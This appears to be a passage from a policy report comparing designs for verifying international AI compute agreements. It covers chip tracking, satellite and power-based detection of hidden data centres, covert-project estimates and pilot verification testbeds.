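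| MIRI's draft | Compulsory declaration of every group above 16 H100-equivalents | Factory monitoring; unmonitored factories must close or stop making AI chips |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Records of who holds chips | Production tracking and caps |
| *A Narrow Path* | Location registry | No production tracking |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Location registry | Production tracking |
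| Cankaya | Outside the design | Outside the design |

MIRI's draft comes closest to requiring a full declaration of the existing stock, and needs one most because its training limit is so low. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and domestic police search for missing chips together, using supply-chain records, compulsory reports and power data. The police would be most useful against owners who hide chips from their own government, and little help if the government itself were cheating.

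RAND's design can tolerate more undeclared chips because it covers only large-scale computing. Cankaya's design is the most vulnerable to them, and would have to be part of an agreement that counts chips by some other method.

### How far concentrated supply helps

Governments could probably count new advanced chips, because only a few plants make them. Inspectors would notice missing output unless staff at those plants helped to conceal it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. They conclude that if new chips cannot leave the system, the parties need to search for hidden capacity only once, when an agreement begins.

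That conclusion assumes that a violator needs advanced chips. As algorithms improve, older chips from simpler factories may be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that even a simple chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its output, so hidden data centres would become a serious problem before hidden factories did. Scher and Thiergart also worry that highly capable AI might help a state develop another way of making chips.

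Concentration helps much less after chips have been packaged, which is when the major smuggling cases began. It also doesn't help locate the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers sold before 2026. Those older chips will become a smaller share of the total as production grows. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock would reach about 136 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and a missing million would be less than 1 per cent of it, down from 5 per cent.

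That might reassure a government that mainly fears a rival gaining a lead. It does not help enforce a fixed limit on training, because the same missing chips could still perform a forbidden run, and better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable.

Delay makes the initial count harder. If smugglers diverted the same share of chips in 2026 as Epoch estimates for 2025, another 1.2 million H100-equivalents would disappear that year. Governments could prevent some of this now, before any treaty, by requiring manufacturers, server makers and resellers to record serial numbers and buyers. Inspectors could later use those records to trace chips.

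## Hidden data centres: what can be found and what cannot

A site that holds undeclared chips draws electricity, gives off heat and employs people, and any of these can lead a verifier to it. Koopmanschap and Barten count the search as successful only if no site large enough to break the agreement remains unknown, so the search gets harder as the compute threshold falls.

### What gives a data centre away

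The methods differ in the signal they use and in whose help they need.

| Method | Signal | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, generators, substations, heat | None |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features, in finer detail and from the side | The suspected state must open its airspace |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | The power company, and usually its government |
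| Suppliers' and financial records, building permits | Purchases of chips and other specialised parts, plans for new buildings | Suppliers, banks or local authorities |
| Informants and interviews | What staff and builders know | None for informants; the state's consent for interviews |
| Intercepted communications | Messages about the project, data traffic | None |
| Sensors on the ground | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Access to the area around the site, open or secret |

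Satellite images are the most useful of these for a first search because a verifier can look anywhere without asking permission. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Low-resolution images show when builders clear the land, and higher-resolution images can show whether a building is in use. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, which covers a site with about 88,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI infers from the coloured traces left in the image by moving cooling-tower fans that one building is in use.

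Thermal images add evidence of activity. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a satellite image with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows heat from the cooling systems and transformers of a bitcoin mine. An AI data centre also turns electricity into heat, so a verifier who saw only the heat would not know which of the two it was.

Much of the public evidence comes from following sites that researchers already knew about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two large data centres, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with milestones their owners had announced. Finding unannounced sites is harder. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, expects to miss some data centres because no news report, rumour or database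 mentions them. It also says the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

Electricity records are weak evidence of a hidden data centre, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also use power around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has counted 137, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Intercepted traffic is even weaker evidence of training inside one building, because the chips exchange their results over internal cables. Ground sensors can detect vibrations even from an underground site, but the verifier needs other evidence first to know where to put them.

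### Four sizes of site

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signals weaken as a site gets smaller. The table is based on their analysis for an owner who is not trying to hide the site, assuming about one kilowatt per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Few buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 other data centres worldwide, plus mines and factories |
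| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers, which are usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. These towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site with 1,000 chips would not show this mismatch.

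A small site also employs fewer people, buys less and attracts less publicity, so there are fewer records and informants that might make up for poor images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that the chances of finding a site drop sharply below that size.

### The test behind the 10-megawatt limit

The figure is based on a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

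Four misses are very little evidence for a limit. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might begin to fail at 4 megawatts or at 9. It might also find small sites more often than the result suggests, because a classifier that normally found half of them would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4).

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten give it as a percentage without the number of sites. If there were 30, for example, the classifier could still miss up to 10 per cent of large sites (3 ÷ 30, by the rule used for Cankaya's random checks).

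A verifier would also need to know the rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. MIRI's draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so analysts would have to use other evidence to rule out nearly all of them before requesting inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this single analysis shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies have better images and can combine several sources, so they may be able to find considerably smaller sites.

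### When the owner wants to hide

Clymer's result would be a poor guide to a secret military project, even with a much larger sample, because a classifier relies on features that data centres normally have. A state hiding one would try to remove those features or choose a place where they would not seem unusual. It could also generate its own electricity, so that no power company had a record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much. It also warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from anything else built there.

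Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images and power records to work better together than either does alone, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. This holds for a careless owner, but a careful one would plan for both methods, so a site that escaped one would be more likely to escape the other. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a verifier can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

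*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Undersea cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts needed, since existing ones already carry far more, and seawater would provide the cooling.

Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about once every half hour. For many repairs, a technician unplugs a connector and plugs it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install spare equipment and route around the failures, but Teague and colleagues expect that to add greatly to the cost and cause long delays.

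They think a working underwater site would be hard to spot. Its heat disperses before reaching the surface except in shallow, calm water, and it would be difficult to locate the source of a sound with microphones. Construction is much easier to detect. Building the capsules takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Analysts can watch the shipyards by satellite and track the ships by their transponders.

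Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would be more likely to build underground or disguise a site as ordinary industry. Their work therefore reduces concern about one exotic route, but not about the more likely ones. The finding about construction probably applies on land too. If a verifier starts keeping images before an agreement, it can check them for building work when an informant names a location years later.

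### What a site below the limit could train

At 40 per cent of full speed, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 perform 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

| H100-equivalents in the site | FLOP in 29 days | FLOP in a year | Likely to be found if the owner is not hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Probably not |
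| 10,000 | 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes |

Against a violator willing to train for a year, satellite images can help enforce only limits of about 10^26 FLOP or higher. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is too low, because a violator could reach it in a year with about 80 H100s. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* ban training at 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 79,000 H100s to reach in a year.

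A violator with few chips also has to keep a larger training run secret for longer. Suppose a site of 10,000 chips has a 3 per cent chance of being discovered each month (an invented figure). It could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in its first month, with a 97 per cent chance of staying hidden. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly eight years, and the chance of staying hidden throughout would fall to 6 per cent. Cankaya's argument that small chances of discovery add up is therefore weaker when the limit on training compute is low, because a hidden site may finish a prohibited run before they do.

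### Why the detection limit matters more each year

The amount of computation needed for a given capability has been falling. MIRI's draft cites a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today with about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also cites a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times in chips' computation per watt, so a site with the same power supply can do more computation every year.

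The next table shows the site a violator would need to match such a model after a year of training, if both trends continue at these rates.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with today's chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000 | 79 megawatts | 79 megawatts |
| 1 | 26,000 | 26 megawatts | 17 megawatts |
| 2 | 8,800 | 8.8 megawatts | 3.4 megawatts |
| 3 | 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts | 0.7 megawatts |
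| 4 | 980 | 1.0 megawatt | 0.15 megawatts |

On these assumptions, the site falls below 10 megawatts within two years. If inspectors track new chips from the factory, a violator will probably have to use old ones, so the column for today's chips applies. Chip tracking would therefore delay the problem by several months but not solve it. Research bans could slow the fall in required computation, if inspectors can enforce them. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that new development methods could make it less effective.

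Developers are also learning to train one model at several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, but each smaller site draws only about a megawatt. Baker and colleagues say spreading out training in this way weakens satellite searches and inspections for undeclared clusters. They expect whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory to remain effective, because neither depends on the size of a building.

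Splitting the work has risks for the violator too. If each of ten sites independently had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The sites would also have to exchange results over outside links. Better training methods reduce that traffic, and encryption hides its contents, but regular exchanges between supposedly unrelated buildings might still attract attention. Finding one small site would not necessarily stop the project, although it might lead investigators to the others.

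A violator's hidden data centres could be in another country. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* excludes from its estimate the computing power that Chinese customers rent outside China, which US export rules generally permit. If only two states signed an agreement, each would have to find out what the other was renting or running in countries with no duty to admit inspectors.

### How the designs respond

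Cankaya leaves the search for undeclared data centres to others. The flexHEG and Shavit designs are meant to control chips before anyone can hide them. Even if that works, the parties would still have to search once for the chips already sold, and a small site they miss could become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

Baker and colleagues rely mainly on people and on tracking hardware, supplemented by several further checks. These include information from companies that supply cooling and other specialised equipment, and an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans to make sure that it has no hidden rooms. Such inspections are useful because a declared data centre is a good place to hide undeclared chips. A thousand extra H100s at a site with 100,000 would add about 1 per cent to its power use, and satellite images would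 show only a large data centre that was already known.

MIRI's draft adds challenge inspections, which can turn a suspicion into proof. They are more useful against large sites than small ones. A state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, which is too little time to remove 10,000 chips but enough to remove 100, since those fit in a single container. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site during that period, but only after they arrive. Inspectors also need a lead before they can request a visit, and a small site provides few leads.

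Koopmanschap and Barten classify challenge inspections as a way to keep monitored chips under control. This is partly why their table lists nothing under hidden capacity for the Compute Pause Button, although that plan includes such inspections. The classification makes the plan look somewhat weaker than it is, but the plan includes no satellites or informants, so inspectors would have little information about where to go.

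Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* all include satellite images and some monitoring of power use. These methods work best for large sites, so they suit the high training limit in *A Narrow Path* fairly well, but they suit the Oxford Martin report less well because it assumes that developers can train a large model across many small data centres.

### How much hidden capacity is tolerable?

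Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden capacity essential to verification, because otherwise an agreement covers only the computing power that states choose to show. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less concerned about hidden capacity in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China put their chips in data centres open to each other's auditors, then raise the permitted level of AI capability together.

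In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, says the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China secretly used the other 1.5 per cent to build the most dangerous military AI it could, he writes, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up.

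These figures are forecasts, and no experiment supports them. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A reader there quotes the group's more detailed estimate, which assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its own part competently. Under those assumptions, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80 per cent confidence interval, so the group allows some chance of a larger share.

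If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the range corresponds to 50,000 to 700,000 of them. The reader gives a median of 1.5 million, but for a scenario that begins when the world has far more chips. A reply points out that this figure does not yet allow for detection after the diversion. That allowance could be large, because the chips must also run. At one kilowatt each, 1.5 million H100s would need 1.5 gigawatts, which would take 150 sites at the 10-megawatt limit. A violator would have to choose between a few large sites, which satellites might reveal, and many small ones, each with people who know about it.

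A hidden 1.5 per cent of chips could be a minor concern under Plan A but fatal to a halt. Under Plan A, the monitored projects have about 66 times as much computing power as a hidden project and continue to expand, so the hidden project falls further behind. Under a halt, the monitored projects stop advancing, while 1.5 per cent of 50 million chips, or 750,000, working together could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and 10^27 FLOP in 39 days.

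The relaxed view also assumes that computing power limits a covert project. The reader who quoted the estimate objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough to reach superintelligence by other methods, and asked what would stop the project from rediscovering algorithms that the agreement forbids. The reply was that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not, so Plan A deliberately lets monitored computing grow and restricts progress in algorithms. This is reasonable if progress continues to need enormous numbers of chips, but it fails if a small team finds a much more efficient method. A lead in computing power may also offer little protection if the hidden model can already help build a biological weapon.

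The AI Futures Project reports a different criticism from Tom Davidson, which he calls adding "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, both countries could quickly turn a much larger stock of chips to the work it had restricted. The growth in chips that makes hidden ones relatively unimportant would then make the race that followed more dangerous. The group says a version that limited computing power instead would be easier to enforce, but it would lose some of the protection that comes from outgrowing a hidden project.

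Both sides agree that verification gets harder over time. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals who distrust each other can no longer make such a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that the gap is decisive for an agreement that aims to keep dangerous models from existing at all, and with a limit as low as MIRI's, the gap already exists. An agreement that lets monitored AI advance can probably tolerate some hidden chips for several years, as long as defences improve as the AI does. The AI Futures Project would start early, because it considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins after AI has started to speed up its own development.

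## How soon the technical layers could be ready

Governments could wait for AI chips with secure monitoring built in, add devices to existing data centres, or begin with inspectors and informants. If they wanted to start early, they would have to rely on whatever methods worked at the time. Most designs combine the three approaches and differ mainly in which ones an agreement should depend on in its first years.

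| Design | Its own estimates of time and cost |
|---|---|
| Shavit | Needs a way to recognise forged transcripts first, then about 232 inspectors for 10 million chips |
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, informants and customs data now; chips that report on themselves may need more research |
| MIRI's catalogue | Interviews and whistleblower programmes in under a year; a guarantee processor designed and tested in under two |
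| FlexHEG studies | One to four years to reach all leading chip designs; 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips stop mattering |
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | Personnel layers with little preparation, technical layers after substantial research; $120 billion to replace 4 million insecure H100s |
| Harack and colleagues (Oxford Martin) | Perhaps several months for an off-chip device, several years for a new chip feature, a few years for a full system |
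| MIRI's draft | Inspectors and cameras at the start, better devices later |
| Cankaya | Deployment in weeks or months, for under 10 per cent and ideally under 1 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware |

These estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. The flexHEG total includes years of waiting for old chips to become obsolete, while the Oxford Martin figure of several months covers designing, building and deploying a single kind of device. Cankaya's figures are requirements, not forecasts, and the weeks or months begin only after engineers have finished their research.

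Nobody has built the network gateway in Cankaya's system as a fixed circuit. The most advanced version he knows of is a reprogrammed commercial network switch, but he thinks engineers could start work on the circuit immediately.

### What governments could add within a year

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines which measures governments could install securely with a year's notice. It expresses the most confidence in the crudest measures, which are removing the fast cables between server racks or limiting how much data they carry. It rates re-executing a sample of outputs as probably feasible. It gives the same rating to compute accounting and a similar check on memory, although nobody had demonstrated a robust version. Regular memory wipes may be impractical, because they would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of the memory in a rack.

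So the measures that could be ready soonest restrict what the chips can do without showing what they are doing. The article doubts that the existing prototypes would slow training much. To expect a substantial slowdown, it would want at least one of three things:

- checks that account for more than 95 per cent of the computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
- re-execution accurate enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the output available for hidden data.

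Existing prototypes of re-execution left about 1 per cent, a hundred times too much, and according to the article no known prototype met any of the three conditions. A later note at the end of its summary gives a more optimistic forecast, that engineers could develop these measures at short notice and would probably build prototypes of some within months.

According to the article, such measures would give governments about an extra year, by which time they might have more robust features inside the chips. With a year of preparation beforehand, the total is about two years, which is within Petrie and Aarne's range for adding checks to new chip designs. Many chips in use would still be older ones, however.

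The cost and speed of network taps depend on where engineers put them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, while optical taps on the much busier links inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $5 billion data centre, that means less than $500,000 at the boundary and $10 million to $75 million inside. Guards and evaluation rooms would cost extra.

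The inside taps also need more research. An optical splitter diverts some of the light from the receiver, and engineers do not yet know whether the fastest links can tolerate the weaker signal. Copper cables are harder to tap than optical ones, because the equipment must read the electrical signal and retransmit it without slowing the chips. Cankaya expects copper taps to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin, and recommends starting with a pilot that covers only inference. Deployment within weeks or months is therefore most plausible for taps at the boundary. Monitoring training may require inside taps as well, so it would probably come later.

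### Amodo's pilot

Amodo is building its pilot in Sheffield, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and a method called DiFR checks whether the declared model could have produced the recorded answers. DiFR runs each answer back through the model and allows for small rounding differences, so its result is statistical, not the exact match that Cankaya prefers. It can detect, for example, that a company has substituted a more heavily compressed version of a model.

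Amodo also has engineers working on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. The company describes what it is building but gives no results. In August 2026 its head, Tom Milton, proposed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) review the pilot and try to disguise training as inference. Milton acknowledges in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Amodo would benefit from the government support he recommends.

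### Lucid's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, which will continue to run the institute's normal work. The equipment should verify claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded.

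In each server, a separate control board starts first. It checks the firmware of the other components, establishes the server's identity and signs the power readings. The processors' confidential computing features attest to the software and the model, while a programmable network card monitors and restricts traffic. Another machine in the cluster compares all this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt.

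The institute's own security team will attack the system. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the two organisations agree before testing begins how they will publish the results, including failures. The attackers will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. To meet its targets, Lucid's equipment must:

- estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent
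- detect any unauthorised move of the chips
- detect network traffic above an approved level.

Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find.

Lucid Computing has allowed 18 months for the project. If it began in August 2026, it would end in February 2028. The company gives targets but no results, and says the system is not good enough for a treaty.

Even complete success would leave large gaps. With a 10 per cent error, a prover with 10,000 H100s could still hide 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, as in the RAND illustration. The check on which model is loaded depends on confidential computing, so the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current confidential computing usually cannot handle the largest models at practical scale.

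The two pilots complement each other. Amodo is testing re-execution but has not announced an independent team of attackers. Lucid has such a team, but its first configuration does not keep the full traffic that Cankaya's system would need for re-execution. Lucid plans to build re-execution prototypes that attackers can test on its partners' clusters.

Lucid Computing also offers researchers free space in a Sunnyvale data centre if they publish their findings. They can test power, network and physical monitoring there, but the company's *Lab Access Program* says the site has no network for large training runs and may not have AI chips.

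### RAND's list of open problems

Baker and colleagues list eleven technical and infrastructure problems that they consider especially important for the three technical layers. The table compares these problems with the work Amodo and Lucid say they are doing. The match is approximate because neither company organises its work around this list.

| Layer | Open problem | Amodo | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
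| On-chip | Verify code, models and data even if the prover disguises them | No | In part, through attestation |
| On-chip | Check that a scanned chip matches its published design | No | No |
| On-chip | Develop open, thoroughly tested security features | No | In part, by attacking and repairing existing ones |
| On-chip | Get these features into leading AI chips | No | No |
| Network taps | Show from traffic between chips that only declared work ran | In part, for inference | In part, by comparing traffic levels with declared jobs |
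| Network taps | Design and make suitable taps | Yes | Yes |
| Network taps | Build small clusters that both sides can secure | In part, by building a system for re-execution | No |
| Analog sensors | Detect code and data made to fool re-execution | Proposed to AISI | Later, if attackers test its re-execution prototypes |
| Analog sensors | Predict a workload's best efficiency and power use | In part | In part |
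| Analog sensors | Design and make suitable sensors | In part | Yes, for power |
| Analog sensors | Make tamper-proof server enclosures | No | No, though attackers will test for tampering |

The pilots do the most work on devices and measurement, and the least on problems that involve chipmakers or require proof that hardware works as claimed. A government could fund more work on taps and sensors immediately, but it would need Nvidia or another large manufacturer to cooperate to get a new security feature into leading chips.

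Amodo's review of the field shows a similar pattern. According to Lucid Computing, it finds significant progress on re-execution algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. It rates four areas as not on track: the security of the machines that repeat the work, reporting to the verifier, assurance that taps are properly installed, and physical security. Attack tests of re-execution had not begun.

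### People and money

Shortages of staff and money partly explain the slow progress. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on technical verification for international agreements, and that total spending so far is under £15 million, perhaps as little as £5 million. By the optimistic cost estimates given to the UN board, one on-chip mechanism may cost more than the whole field has spent.

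More money was becoming available in 2026. The organisers of the May workshop offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. Milton suggests that AISI set up its own verification team and says even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

Commercial demand could also speed up development. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which model is running is feasible with current methods and would help companies detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that ties each output to a particular set of weights. Companies have less commercial reason to prove how much computation went into training, and the workshop summary treats such proofs as a direction for future research. Tools for checking that an approved model is running may therefore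 arrive before tools for limiting training runs, although most of the designs are meant to limit training.

### From a friendly laboratory to a hostile state

Most of the evidence for the technical layers consists of theoretical arguments or tests of single components. Kimpson and colleagues measured power use, and Cankaya repeated computations exactly on several types of chip, but the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues specify existed only as a slow simulation. None of the papers compared here reports a test of a complete system against an adversary. Such tests matter because a system can fail even when each component works. For example, a tap may record traffic perfectly and re-execution may be exact, but the system still fails if a technician connects the tap to the wrong cable.

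Lucid's testbed will come closer to real conditions, but its host wants the experiment to succeed. A hostile state would control the building, the electricity supply and the staff.

The testbed is also tiny. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times as many chips as Lucid's two servers. Lucid says the hardest parts of scaling up are the number of devices and ensuring that they are properly installed. If every eight-chip server needed its own control board and network card, such a site would need 25,000 devices in 12,500 servers. At one hour per server, 50 technicians could install them in about six weeks, not including time to inspect their work.

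### What a convincing test would measure

A convincing test would install a complete system in a working data centre and let both sides try to cheat. One team would act as the prover and hide forbidden training among thousands of legitimate jobs. Another would act as the verifier and try to steal the prover's secrets. Independent organisers would know which jobs were forbidden and score both teams.

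They would first count missed violations. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the verifier would have to catch about 300 hidden runs in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. The attempts would also have to differ from one another, because catching the same trick 300 times is little evidence that the verifier would catch a different one.

A system that flags everything would catch every violation, so the organisers would also need several months of honest operation to measure false alarms. Lucid's published targets do not include a false alarm rate.

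To measure leakage, the organisers could store a long random number with the model's weights and see how many of its digits the verifier's team recovered. Britain tried something similar for weapons inspections in 1988 and 1990, when it held mock inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets.

The cost should include guards, evaluation rooms and lost computing time as well as the devices, or comparing it with Cankaya's 1 per cent target would be misleading. To measure installation time fairly, the organisers should use technicians who did not design the equipment and have only its published instructions.

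Milton wants AISI to host joint experiments with other governments and companies, and hopes the international experiments can take place in 2027. His model is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions. If American and Chinese specialists both attacked the same system, the results would persuade each government more than a company's tests would. But an intelligence agency that found a way to defeat the equipment might keep the method secret for later use. A joint experiment would therefore give better evidence about false alarms, cost and installation time than about how many violations a determined state could hide.
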